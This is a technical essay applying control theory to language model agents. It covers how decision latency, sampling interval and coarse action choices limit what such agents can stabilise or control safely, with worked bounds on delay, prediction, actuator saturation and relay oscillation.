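# Decision latency and control granularity as limits on safe language model agents

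## The timing of an agent's decisions

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as words. The program gives the model a description of the situation, the model writes an answer, and the program turns that answer into a mouse click, a database query or a steering command. The cycle then repeats with an updated description. Engineers call such a cycle a feedback loop and the thing it controls the *plant*, which could be a vehicle, a server cluster or a game. By the early 1950s, they had much of the mathematics for loops in which the controller observes the plant only at intervals.

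Language models are unusually slow controllers. The digital controller in a car's brakes computes its next command in milliseconds, while a language model may need anything from a fraction of a second to several minutes. If the system it controls keeps changing in the meantime, the model's answer is based on an outdated state. Both this delay and the coarseness of the agent's actions limit what it can control safely.

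### One decision, step by step

A decision begins with an observation at time $t_o$, when the program takes a screenshot, reads a sensor or copies the state of a game into text. The program then sends the result to the server that runs the model. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides a request's time on the server into three parts. The request first waits in a queue for a time $T_s$. During *prefill*, which takes $T_p$, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces its first token (a word or a fragment of one). During *decode*, which takes $T_d$, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, since each depends on those before it.

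A person reading a chat can start on the first words while the rest arrive, but an agent usually needs the complete command before it can act. The relevant delay for an agent is therefore the time to the last token, $T_s + T_p + T_d$.

The model often answers by requesting a tool, such as a web search or a test run. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. A decision with three tool calls in a row therefore involves four calls to the model and three waits for tools between the observation and the action.

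At time $t_r$ the agent has its answer, and even then the action may have to wait. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, built a test from six kinds of video game that keep running while the model computes, and they separate two quantities that casual talk of "delay" runs together. With $t_a$ as the moment when the action takes effect,

$$\text{response latency } L = t_r - t_o, \qquad \text{action age } A = t_a - t_o.$$

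One of their recorded episodes of Snake shows the difference between response latency and action age. The snake moves once every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201 a left turn was safe, and the model chose it, but the response latency was 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved one square further down, and the turn led into a fatal decoy at tick 203. The action age, counted to that tick, was up to 1.33 seconds. Outcomes depend on the action age because the action affects the plant in its state at $t_a$.

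The plant still needs a command while the model computes. In the games of Pan and colleagues, the previous command stays in force, so Mario keeps running at the enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Control engineers call this a *hold*, or a zero-order hold if the command is constant. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 web and game tasks, substitutes a "wait" command whenever the model finishes without a valid action. Whether such a *fallback action* is harmless depends on the plant. Waiting is harmless on a static web page, but for a vehicle on a bend, keeping the last steering angle and releasing the wheel are both bad, in different ways.

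### From tokens to seconds

Most of the response latency comes from the length of the text, and the conversion is simple:

$$L \approx \text{time to first token} + (\text{tokens generated}) \times (\text{time per token}).$$

One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of independent measurements, lists a speed of 48 tokens per second at the model's high reasoning setting, or one token every 21 milliseconds. A curve that the research organisation Epoch AI fitted to its own measurements of the model gives a time to first token of about 2.5 seconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. If the agent writes 300 tokens, enough for a paragraph or two of reasoning and a command, the total is 2.5 + 300/48, or roughly 8.8 seconds. A bare command of 20 tokens would take 2.9 seconds, about 2.5 of them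 before the first token.

The number of tokens a model generates varies far more than the speed at which it generates them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra ran at 45 to 49 tokens per second across its five reasoning settings, but the wait for the first token of the answer, after any hidden reasoning, ranged from 3.07 seconds at the lowest setting to 200.35 seconds at the highest. At 45 tokens per second, 200 seconds is enough for about 9,000 tokens of reasoning. A model can therefore become faster on the same hardware by writing less, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

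Longer prompts also delay the response. Epoch AI measures time to first token, which includes the upload, the network, the queue, prefill and the return trip. For another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, this time rose from 2.34 seconds with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens to 15.14 seconds with one of about 850,000. An agent that appends every observation to its prompt will therefore slow down as it works, unless the program trims the history or the server can reuse its earlier processing.

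Nor is the time per token a constant. The latency model in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) has a prefill term and a decode term. For a prompt of $x$ tokens, an answer of $y$ tokens and a server that handles $B$ requests together, they add up to

$$L = (ax^2 + bx + c) + y\,(d + eB + fBx),$$

where the other letters are constants for a given model and machine. The product $fBx$ means that each token takes longer when the prompt is long and the server busy. An agent's latency thus depends partly on how many strangers are using the same model, which is awkward for anyone who wants to guarantee a deadline.

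To keep such accidents out of their comparisons, Tang and colleagues also ran tests with a Token Clock, which advances the environment by $n/64$ seconds for every $n$ tokens generated, regardless of how much real time passes. The rate of 64 tokens per second is close to the speeds of current services, and 640 tokens of deliberation take ten simulated seconds on any hardware.

### Latency and throughput

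How late an action arrives is separate from how often actions arrive. The *sampling interval*, written $T$, is the time between one observation that the agent uses for a decision and the next. Observations that the agent does not use do not shorten it. The environments of Tang and colleagues produce one frame per second, but a model that computes through several frames misses the ones in between and receives only the latest when it finishes. Similarly, an agent that needs five seconds per decision has a sampling interval of five seconds, even if its camera takes thirty pictures a second.

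An agent that works strictly in sequence, observing again only when its last action has taken effect, has a sampling interval $T$ equal to its action age $A$. If both are 4 seconds, each action is based on an observation that is 4 seconds old when the action takes effect. The action stays in force for another 4 seconds, so the information controlling the plant is 8 seconds old just before the next action replaces it. Communications engineers call this the age of information, and *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) describes it as a sawtooth that rises steadily until an update arrives, then drops to the age of that update. With constant timing, it moves between $A$ and $A + T$. The upper value is also the agent's worst reaction time, since an event that occurs just after one observation is not seen until the next.

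Adding computers shortens only one of these terms, the interval between actions. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) run several copies of a model in parallel, with staggered starts. Four copies of the 4-second agent, started one second apart, deliver an action every second, but each action is still based on an observation 4 seconds old. The worst age falls from 8 seconds to 5, and more copies cannot bring it below 4. The starts must be staggered because four copies that started together would finish together, and three of the four answers would be redundant.

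So throughput (answers per second) can rise fourfold while latency stays the same. Riemer and colleagues point out that this is good enough when the plant evolves predictably, because an agent can work out from an old observation where things will be when its action takes effect. Errors come from random changes in the plant during the delay. Information that is 4 seconds old is therefore much less of a problem for an agent stacking boxes in an empty warehouse than for one that shares the floor with people.

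Higher throughput sometimes makes latency worse. Most servers process many users' requests in one batch to spread the cost of loading the model's weights from memory, which *SiFAR* (2026) describes as trading latency for total output. Similarly, a server that is never idle handles the most requests per hour but also has the longest queue. An agent's designer can therefore learn very little from a provider's total capacity figures about how old the agent's actions will be. Average latency isn't sufficient without the frequency of updates either, as *Information Latency* (2026) argues for information systems in general.

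### Coarse and fine control

*Control granularity* means how finely an agent can act, and the phrase covers three different things.

The duration of an action is how long a command stays in force before another can replace it. A driver who can change the steering angle ten times a second has finer control than one who can change it only every two seconds, even with the same wheel. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, designers often apply each chosen action for several steps of the environment, a practice called *action repeat* or frame skip.

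Control granularity also depends on the number of distinct actions available. In the running game Temple, as Pan and colleagues set it up, the model can only wait, move left, move right, jump, slide or activate a special power. A heater with a dial allows many more actions than the two allowed by an on-off switch. Software that carries out the model's choices can partly make up for a short list of actions. In the flying game River, the model picks a lane and a converter turns that choice into continuous steering.

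Decisions also differ in the size of the commitment, meaning how much a single decision settles. A key press settles almost nothing. A tool call may start a database migration that runs for minutes and leaves the database partly changed if someone stops it halfway. A whole plan can settle what the agent does for the next hour. Roboticists use the term *action chunk* for a sequence of different actions that comes from one decision and is carried out before or while the model computes the next sequence. The Mario interface uses action chunks made of button presses assigned to future time slots.

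A single interface can give the model coarse control in some respects and fine control in others. In Bird, a game of flapping through gaps between pipes, the model has only eight options, and each commits it to a complete schedule of flaps that continues between responses. The timing of flaps within a schedule can still be quite precise.

Large commitments help a slow agent because following a plan until its next answer is better than holding a frozen command. But the later steps of a plan rely on older information than the first. If a plan takes effect with an action age of 4 seconds and runs for 10 seconds, its last step relies on an observation that is 14 seconds old. A program can catch some of the resulting errors by checking the plan against the present state. The Tetris interface does this when a response arrives, and if the falling piece can no longer reach the column the model chose,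 the program may ask the model again.

### Stable and safe

Delay and coarse control can make a loop unstable or unsafe, and the two problems have different remedies. A loop is *stable* if small deviations from the intended state stay small or die out. It is *safe* if the state never enters a region that someone has declared unacceptable.

Take a vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is $v^2/2b$ = 100/10 = 10 metres. Until the command to brake takes effect it rolls on at full speed, so the distance it needs from the moment of observation is

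$$d = vA + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10A + 10 \text{ metres},$$

with the action age $A$ in seconds. Every second costs another 10 metres. An agent with an action age of half a second stops within 15 metres; the 8.8-second decision computed above would need 98. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead, any action age over 0.8 seconds means a collision, however good the decision.

The agent in this crash makes one decision, which is correct, and the vehicle slows smoothly but stops too far ahead, so instability is not the cause. The formula is also optimistic, because it measures the delay from an observation that already shows the pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears just after an observation, the sampling interval adds to the delay. An agent that works in sequence with an action age of one second then needs 30 metres to stop, and four staggered copies of it need 22.5 metres. Adding more copies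 cannot reduce the distance below 20 metres.

Instability requires repeated correction. Suppose the same agent has to keep the vehicle in the middle of its lane, but its view of the road is a second old. It keeps steering left after the vehicle has passed the middle, sees the error late, and then steers too far right. Each swing may be wider than the last. Whether the swings grow depends on how strongly the agent corrects and on the *delay margin*, the largest added delay at which a loop stays stable.

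A control loop can also be unstable but safe. A server cluster that needs ten machines might switch between eight and twelve indefinitely because its controller always reacts late. This wastes money, but users won't notice if eight machines can carry the load for as long as each shortage lasts. A proof of stability therefore cannot replace a safety argument, which also needs facts about the surroundings, such as the distance to the pedestrian, the state of the brakes, or the spare capacity of eight machines.

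### Tasks without a live clock

This problem does not affect much of what people use agents for. A contract does not change while a model reads it, so a summary that takes three minutes can be identical to one that takes three seconds. The same is true of code on a private branch, which is a copy of a program that nobody else is running. In these cases, slowness costs money and tries the user's patience, but the agent still acts on the same state it observed.

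Timing matters in a task if the outcome would change were the environment paused while the model computes. Researchers can test this by running the same task on a *live clock*, where the environment keeps changing during the computation, and on a *paused clock*, where it is frozen. Most well-known agent benchmarks have no live clock. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld, which cover web browsing and ordinary computer work, advance only after the model has responded, as do game collections such as SmartPlay and BALROG. A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model is competent, but it doesn't show whether the model can act in time.

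The kind of software an agent uses doesn't determine whether its environment waits for it. Tang and colleagues' web tasks include booking cinema seats that other customers are taking and bidding in an auction that is about to close, so a browser agent can face real deadlines, just as an agent playing Mario does. Code written on a private branch enters a changing environment when someone deploys it to a service with users. Even when an agent's environment stays still, its supervisor has to keep up with the agent's own actions. A *blocking monitor* is a check that must finish before the agent's action goes ahead, so the agent has to wait. A *non-blocking monitor* runs during or after the action, and has to catch up with an agent that may already have issued its next command.

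## Control theory: how much delay a loop can bear

How old an observation may be depends on how fast the plant runs away when nobody corrects it. The simplest plant that runs away has a single number as its state, the deviation $x$ from the intended value, and obeys

$$\dot x = ax + u, \qquad a > 0,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the deviation changes and $u$ is the agent's command. Without a command the deviation grows as $e^{at}$. It doubles every $\ln 2/a \approx 0.69/a$ seconds, the plant's *doubling time*. A broom balanced on a palm behaves roughly like this as it begins to tip, and so does an overloaded service whose failed requests come back as retries.

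The agent pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, $u = -kx$, where $k$ is called the *gain*. If the agent saw and acted continuously, with no delay, the plant would follow $\dot x = (a-k)x$, and any gain above $a$ would bring the deviation back to zero. Sampling and delay also impose a maximum gain, and the agent can no longer stabilize the plant once that maximum falls to $a$.

### Looking only now and then

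Suppose first that the agent observes $x$ exactly at times 0, $T$, $2T$ and so on, acts at once, and holds each command until the next. Solving the equation over one interval gives

$$x_{n+1} = \left[e^{aT} - \frac{k}{a}\left(e^{aT}-1\right)\right] x_n .$$

The deviation shrinks if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. A bracket above 1 means that the correction is too weak to stop the growth, and one below −1 means that each correction overshoots by more than the last. Together the two conditions are

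$$a < k < a\coth\!\left(\frac{aT}{2}\right),$$

where coth, the hyperbolic cotangent, is large for small arguments and falls towards 1 for large ones. At $aT = 1$ the ceiling is $2.16a$, so the agent can be wrong about the right gain by a factor of two. At $aT = 3$ the ceiling is $1.105a$, and at $aT = 5$ it is $1.014a$.

The range of stabilising gains never shrinks to zero, so in theory an agent could stabilise this plant however rarely it took observations. But at $aT = 5$, an interval of about seven doubling times, it would have to know both the plant and the strength of its own commands to within 1.4 percent. It also could not respond to shocks between observations, and one that arrived just after an observation would grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, before the next.

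### Acting on an observation that is one decision old

When a language model agent works in sequence, each command takes effect one interval after its observation. With a fixed gain, the deviation now follows

$$x_{n+1} = e^{aT}x_n - g\,x_{n-1}, \qquad g = \frac{k}{a}\left(e^{aT}-1\right).$$

Solutions of the form $z^n$ satisfy $z^2 - e^{aT}z + g = 0$, and the loop is stable if both roots $z$ are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is $g$, so $g$ must be below 1. To keep the larger root from reaching 1, $g$ must also exceed $e^{aT}-1$. Both can hold only if $e^{aT}$ is less than 2:

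$$aT < \ln 2 .$$

The interval must therefore be shorter than the doubling time. Under the two conditions on $g$, a correction has to outweigh the growth over one interval, but it must not exceed the old deviation that prompted it, or the overshoots will grow. Once the deviation doubles between decisions, no correction can meet both conditions.

GPT-6 Astra takes 8.8 seconds per decision, as worked out earlier. Under this limit, if it reacts in fixed proportion to what it last saw, it cannot stabilize any plant of this kind whose deviations double in less time than that.

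Staggered copies of the agent help a little. If the action age is $n$ intervals, the same algebra gives the condition $e^{aT} < 1 + 1/n$. A single agent with an action age of 4 seconds needs a plant with a doubling time above 4 seconds. Four copies started a second apart lower that limit to 3.1 seconds, and adding more copies can't lower it below about 2.8 seconds.

### The hold as an extra delay

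That floor of 2.8 seconds comes from the case of continuous feedback with a constant delay $\tau$:

$$\dot x(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau).$$

At the border between stability and instability the deviation swings at a constant size with some frequency $\omega$. Putting such a swing into the equation gives $k\cos\omega\tau = a$ and $k\sin\omega\tau = \omega$, and hence

$$\tau = \frac{\arctan(\omega/a)}{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{k^2-a^2}.$$

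This $\tau$ is the loop's delay margin. It is always less than $1/a$ and approaches that value only as $k$ falls toward $a$. A simple gain can therefore stabilize the loop only if $a\tau < 1$. Raising $k$ shrinks the margin, which is $0.60/a$ at $k = 2a$.

The formula for continuous feedback also roughly covers agents that hold their commands, because a hold acts like an extra delay of about $T/2$. On average, while a held command is in force, it is half an interval older than when it took effect. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, derives the same result mathematically, showing that a hold affects slow signals like a delay of half a sampling interval, to first order. For the sequential agent, the average age is $T + T/2 = 1.5T$. The condition $1.5\,aT < 1$ then gives $aT < 0.67$, close to the exact limit of 0.69.

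The approximation is accurate only when the plant changes little within an interval. For the agent with fresh observations, it gives a limit of $aT = 2$, but the exact window is still 31 percent wide at that point.

### The limit for every fixed linear rule

A cleverer controller could do more than multiply the last observation by a constant. It could average past observations, react to the trend, or take account of its own earlier commands. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, asked how far any such rule can go, provided it is *linear* (doubling every input doubles the output) and *time-invariant* (the rule itself never changes). They describe the plant by its poles, which for present purposes are the growth rates of its natural motions. The plant $\dot x = ax + u$ has one pole, at $a$. For a plant with a real unstable pole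 at $p$, they proved that no linear time-invariant controller has a delay margin above

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{2}{p}.$$

Their proof replaces the delay with a simpler element that also shifts the timing of every oscillation without changing its size. As the shift increases, this element eventually cancels the unstable motion, and the controller can no longer influence that motion. The loop must have become unstable by then. A delay that produces the same shift at the critical frequency is shorter than $2/p$.

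For a plant with one unstable pole and no further complications, such as $\dot x = ax+u$, controllers can be designed to tolerate delays arbitrarily close to the bound of $2/p$. But Middleton and Miller warn that they do not intend these controllers for practical use. In their worked example, the controllers close to the limit had very poor gain margins, so a small error in the assumed strength of the plant's response would make the loop unstable. The simple gain has the same weakness when the delay is near $1/a$, because the gain must then be only slightly larger than $a$.

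The theorem concerns an uncertain delay, so a single controller has to work at every delay from zero up to the margin. That fits a language model whose answers take anywhere from one second to several minutes, but it is stricter than requiring the controller to handle one known, constant delay.

Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from Lund University, puts the unstable pole of an ordinary bicycle at about 2.6 per second. At that rate, the bicycle's lean doubles in 0.27 seconds, and the bound on delay is 0.77 seconds. The model that lost at Snake took 0.82 seconds to answer, which exceeds the bound, so no fixed linear rule could keep the bicycle upright at every delay from zero up to that.

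The same lecture gives a rule of thumb with some safety margin. The highest frequency at which the loop still corrects effectively must be above the unstable pole $p$ and below $\pi/2$ divided by the delay $\tau$. Both conditions can hold only if $p\tau < \pi/2 \approx 1.57$.

In this example, two agents with latencies of 0.5 and 19 seconds try to control a plant with a doubling time of 2 seconds ($a = 0.35$ per second). GPT-6 Astra can generate about 800 tokens of reasoning and command in 19 seconds. The table applies each limit to this plant, then shows which plants the slower agent could handle.

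| Kind of loop | Condition | Longest delay if deviations double in 2 s | Shortest doubling time at a delay of 19 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential agent, fixed gain | $aT < 0.69$ | 2.0 s | 19 s |
| Continuous feedback, fixed gain | $a\tau < 1$ | 2.9 s | 13.2 s |
| Rule of thumb of Automatic Control LTH | $a\tau < 1.57$ | 4.5 s | 8.4 s |
| Any linear time-invariant controller, by Middleton and Miller | $a\tau < 2$ | 5.8 s | 6.6 s |

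The half-second agent passes every test comfortably. When it works in sequence, it can use any gain between $a$ and $5.3a$, and with a gain of $1.9a$ the deviation eventually shrinks by about 40 percent per decision. The 19-second agent fails every test, and it misses even the most lenient limit by a factor of more than three.

### Plants that forgive delay

Middleton and Miller also list cases in which the tolerable delay has no upper limit. A stable plant tolerates any delay because it stays stable even if the controller does nothing. There is also no limit for plants whose only unstable poles lie at zero. These plants, such as the water level in a tank or a queue of jobs, drift when pushed, but their deviation does not grow exponentially. Miller and a colleague had already shown that linear controllers whose rule varies periodically in time can achieve any delay margin, even on plants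 with exponential growth.

For language model agents, the queue is probably the most relevant of these. Peng, Lennartson and Fransson, in *On the Choice of Sampling Period and Robust Pole Placement*, note that buffers in transport, chemical plants and data networks behave much like $\dot x = u$ with a delay. Setting $a = 0$ in the equations above gives the condition $k\tau < \pi/2$, which a small enough gain satisfies at any delay, but a smaller gain makes the response slower. An agent with a delay of 19 seconds must keep its gain below 0.083 per second, so it can order the removal of at most about 8 percent of the backlog it sees per second. If it uses the higher gain that a faster agent could use, it will destabilise a plant that was harmless.

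If a plant first responds in the wrong direction, its achievable delay margin can fall far below the $2/p$ that its growth rate suggests, and Middleton and Miller show that it can shrink to zero. A bicycle that steers with its rear wheel responds this way. According to the Lund lecture, at about 0.8 metres per second its unstable motion and its wrong-way response cancel, and steering can no longer stabilise it.

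### What prediction recovers

An agent that knows how old its observation will be can aim at the state the plant will have by then. With $t_o$, $t_a$ and the action age $A$ as before, the predicted deviation is

$$\hat x(t_a) = e^{aA}x(t_o) + \int_{t_o}^{t_a} e^{a(t_a-s)}u(s)\,ds .$$

The first term projects the old observation forward. The integral adds the effect of commands that the agent has already issued but whose results it has not yet observed. People often make the mistake of ignoring these pending effects, as when someone in a shower turns the tap further because the water is still cold, although the first turn would have been enough. An agent makes the same mistake when it orders more servers while those it has already ordered are still starting up.

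If the prediction is exact and the agent multiplies $\hat x$ by its gain, the delay drops out of the stability condition. The sequential agent is then stable over the same wider range of gains as the agent with fresh observations, $a < k < a\coth(aT/2)$. For the half-second agent, the upper limit rises from $5.3a$ to $11.6a$. Even the 19-second agent becomes stable in theory, but only if its gain is right to within 0.3 percent.

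Correcting for a delay requires knowing its length, but a language model cannot predict how long its answer will take when it starts writing. A program around the model can either apply every answer at a fixed deadline or correct the command once the actual delay is known. Wittenmark and colleagues simulated a small motor whose controller was meant to run every 10 milliseconds but ran at random intervals between 2 and 18 milliseconds, and the motor followed its target poorly. When the controller measured each interval and recalculated its coefficients, it performed well with the same irregular timing.

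Even the best predictor multiplies any error in the observation by $e^{aA}$, which is 1.19 for the half-second agent and 724 for the 19-second agent. Errors in the model of the plant also have a larger effect when the delay is longer. If the true growth rate is 5 percent higher than the agent's estimate, an uncontrolled deviation will be 1 percent larger than predicted after half a second and 39 percent larger after 19 seconds.

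Then there are disturbances that arrive after the observation. Suppose that small random pushes act on the plant all the time, and that on a plant without growth they would spread the deviation by a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in one second. On the growing plant, the part that arrives within the action age has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{e^{2aA}-1}{2a}},$$

which comes to $0.77\sigma$ for an action age of half a second and about $870\sigma$ for 19 seconds. The agent has not yet responded to any of these pushes, so no controller of any kind can keep the deviation smaller than this on average. The 19-second agent may have a perfect model and a stable loop and still be useless.

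### The point of no return

Real actuators have limits. A motor has a greatest force and a cluster a greatest number of machines. If the command can never exceed $U$ in either direction, the best the agent can do against a positive deviation is $u = -U$, and then

$$\dot x = ax - U .$$

When $x > U/a$, the right-hand side is positive, so the deviation grows even at full counterforce. Past that point, the agent cannot recover the plant, however quickly or intelligently it acts. A steady outward disturbance of strength $W$ lowers this boundary to $(U-W)/a$.

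An uncorrected deviation that starts at $x_0$ reaches the boundary when $x_0e^{at} = U/a$. The time left to act is therefore

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{U}{a\,x_0} = (\text{doubling time}) \times \log_2\frac{U}{a\,x_0}.$$

Detecting a deviation at half the size gives only one more doubling time to respond, because the time left depends on the logarithm of the deviation's size. If the deviation doubles every 2 seconds and the boundary is at 1 metre, detecting it at 10 centimetres leaves 6.6 seconds, at 1 centimetre 13.3 seconds, and at 1 millimetre 19.9 seconds.

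In the worst case, a sequential agent takes twice its latency to react. The half-second agent can then recover the plant from a shock of up to 70 centimetres. The 19-second agent may take 38 seconds to react, so it can only recover the plant from a shock of up to 0.002 millimetres.

This assumes that the agent applies no force while it computes. Holding a command can be worse. If the plant starts at its target and a wrong command at full force stays in place, the deviation after a time $t$ is $(U/a)(e^{at}-1)$, which reaches the point of no return after exactly one doubling time. For an unstable plant, the choice of fallback action and a limit on the strength of held commands therefore matter as much as the latency.

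With limited actuators, a loop around an unstable plant is stable only locally, for deviations small enough for the actuators to correct. The combination of instability and saturating actuators was a main theme of the control engineer Gunter Stein's December 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989). Earlier that year, a prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter aircraft, had crashed, leaving its pilot with minor injuries. The abstract of the lecture's printed version (Stein, 2003) attributes deaths to inadequate control of unstable systems.

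### How often to observe

So far the agent has known the state exactly at each observation. When a plant has several motions at once, an agent that observes it too seldom can also mistake a fast oscillation for a slow one, an effect called *aliasing*. Wittenmark and colleagues give the example of two oscillations, at 0.1 and 0.9 cycles per second, that give identical samples when measured once a second. Similarly, if a server's load swings with a period of 4 seconds and an agent checks it every 5 seconds, the agent will see a swing with a period of 20 seconds. It will then add and remove machines in response to a slow swing that does not exist.

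Samples identify a signal uniquely only if the sampling frequency is more than twice the highest frequency in the signal (Shannon's sampling theorem). Engineers therefore filter out oscillations too fast for the sampling rate before they sample, because afterwards these can't be told apart from slower ones. For a software agent, the equivalent is to report the average load since the last observation and not just the current load. Filtering adds delay, which Peng and colleagues treat as one and a half sampling intervals for their filter.

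A system can also behave badly between samples even when every sampled value is good. If the load swings with a period of exactly 5 seconds, the agent that checks it every 5 seconds reads the same value each time. The usual mathematical model of a sampled system misses the swing too, because it describes the plant only at the sampling instants. A safety argument has to cover the whole interval between samples, including the largest excursion within it.

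Rules for choosing the sampling interval call for many more than Shannon's two samples per cycle. Wittenmark and colleagues recommend an interval $h$ with $\omega h$ between 0.1 and 0.6, where $\omega$ is the desired natural frequency of the controlled system. This gives roughly 10 to 60 observations per cycle, so an agent that observes once every 5 seconds should not try to shape motions with a period much under a minute.

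Peng and colleagues looked for the sampling interval at which performance was about 20 percent worse than with nearly continuous control, while keeping the controller's noise sensitivity and stability margins at comparable levels. For a buffer with a delay, a sampling frequency 25 times the bandwidth (roughly, the highest frequency the loop can follow) was enough without a filter, but with one, it had to be 58 times. For a second plant, the figures were 14 without a filter and 50 with one. They recommend 50 to 60 times the bandwidth, where textbooks had suggested 10 to 20. All these rules are for good performance, and a loop that breaks them may still be stable.

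### The same interval with a different controller

Whether an interval is too long depends on the controller as well as the plant. Wittenmark and colleagues show this with the arm that moves the read head of a disk drive. A voltage accelerates the arm, so the plant has two poles at zero and no exponential growth. They designed a continuous controller, then approximated it with a program that acts once every $h$ time units, where the unit matches the speed of the intended response. At $h = 0.3$ the arm overshot slightly more and settled slightly later than with the continuous controller. At $h = 1.4$ the same program made the loop unstable.

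They then designed a controller for $h = 1.4$. It uses the last two observations and its own previous command, and it brings the arm to its target in two steps. Its largest command is the same size as the continuous controller's. The arm can therefore be controlled at an interval of 1.4, but that interval is too long for a rule designed to make corrections sooner.

To move the arm one unit, the two-step controller plans to accelerate it with a command of $1/h^2$ for one interval and brake it with $-1/h^2$ for the next. The command is 0.51 at $h = 1.4$ but would be 11.1 at $h = 0.3$, about 22 times as large, which is one reason to be wary of such plans at short intervals. The arm runs without feedback within each interval, so the controller can't correct for a knock during the move until the next observation.

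The example suggests that a language model agent may fail with a strategy copied from fast controllers, or from people who can watch continuously, where a strategy designed for the agent's actual pace would succeed. A slow agent should commit to commands whose effect it can calculate over the whole interval, which requires a good model of the plant.

### When the agent has to learn the plant

Römer, Brunke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Data All That Matters?*, measured how a better model and more frequent control substitute for each other. They simulated a quadrotor, a small aircraft with propellers, moving in a vertical plane. The controller began with no knowledge of how the quadrotor flies. They used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to estimate the dynamics from noisy samples, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. They then calculated the lowest control frequency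 at which they could guarantee stability near hover for all dynamics within the range of uncertainty.

With too little data, the method often found no stabilising controller. As the data grew, the decision frequency required for stability fell by up to two thirds. Performance showed the same trade-off between data and frequency. Reaching a certain score took 800 data points at 18 decisions a second, but only 400 at 24. With 350 data points, going from 14 to 18 decisions a second reduced a combined measure of deviation and effort by 42 percent.

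Frequent feedback lets an agent work with a poor model because it corrects the resulting errors before they grow. In the one-number plant, the range of gains that work narrows as $aT$ increases. The agent can be wrong about the plant by a factor of two at $aT = 1$, but it has to be right to within 1.4 percent at $aT = 5$.

A language model that decides once every few seconds depends almost wholly on its model of the plant. Römer and colleagues measured only 10 to 30 decisions a second on one simulated aircraft, so their results do not show how much data would make up for a rate a hundred times lower. For a plant with a short doubling time, random pushes alone may make control at such a low rate impossible.

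### How far to trust the linear limits

The aircraft industry has tested how useful such calculations are. NASA's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole at about 6 per second, and its deviations doubled in 0.12 seconds. Its designers could not meet the military's standard safety margins, and the teams argued for years about who was doing something wrong. Stein later pointed out that a calculation on the back of an envelope would have settled the matter. It uses a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. If $|S(\omega)|$ is the factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, then for a plant with one unstable pole $p$, and under mild conditions,

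$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi p .$$

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and the total amplification required rises with $p$. Actuators and computers work only up to some frequency, so the amplification must occur below it. Stein assumed that the X-29 could use frequencies up to 40 radians per second and had to perform well up to 3. This gives a peak amplification of $e^{(6\pi+3)/40} \approx 1.7$, but guaranteeing the required timing margin would have needed a peak of 1.3 or less.

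Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* rechecked the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. The figure of 40 was appropriate, but for a different reason than Stein had given. It came mainly from the actuators together with the control law, which had raised the usable range from about 25. For the newer X-59, an estimate from the hardware alone put the peak amplification too low, although the margins calculated directly from the models were acceptable. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

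A language model is neither linear nor time-invariant, so the bound of $2/p$ does not strictly apply to it. Two limits do apply to any controller: a shock grows by a factor of $e^{aA}$ before the controller first responds, and the controller cannot recover from a deviation beyond $U/a$. If an agent's latency violates either limit, a better model will help only if it is faster.

Passing the tests proves much less, because nobody knows the gain of a language model, which may change with the wording of the prompt. Researchers have only begun to write stability conditions for such agents. The plant is also rarely linear, except for small deviations, and Wittenmark and colleagues list the sampling of nonlinear systems among the problems without a satisfactory solution. Many plants that agents face have no doubling time. A cinema seat, for example, is free until someone else books it, so only the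 deadline matters to an agent that wants it.

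## Control theory: coarse actions and sustained oscillation

In the calculations so far, the agent can match the size of each correction to the size of the deviation. Many agents can only choose from a short list of commands, such as adding or removing a server, and each command has its full effect however small the deviation is. If such an agent also receives information about the plant late, it overshoots first one way and then the other.

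### Two actions and a late view

Take a plant that moves at a constant rate $U$ in whichever direction the agent pushes it and has no growth of its own. The agent always pushes toward the target, but it judges the direction from an observation that is $\tau$ seconds old:

$$\dot x(t) = -U\,\operatorname{sign}\,x(t-\tau).$$

Suppose the deviation crosses zero on its way up. The command changes $\tau$ seconds later, when the deviation has reached $U\tau$. The plant needs $\tau$ seconds to return to zero, and then travels the other way for another $\tau$ seconds before the command changes again. It therefore swings between $U\tau$ and $-U\tau$, with

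$$\text{amplitude} = U\tau, \qquad \text{period} = 4\tau.$$

Engineers call an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size and period a *limit cycle*. Fridman, Fridman and Shustin prove in *Steady Modes in Relay Systems with Delay* that the oscillation in this loop never dies out. The loop also has faster, smaller cycles, with periods of $4\tau/5$, $4\tau/9$ and so on, but they are unstable, so in practice the loop settles into the slow, large one. Without the delay, the agent could hold the deviation at zero by switching back and forth infinitely fast. One of the paper's practical examples is fuel injection in cars, where the controller relies on delayed sensor readings of the exhaust gas.

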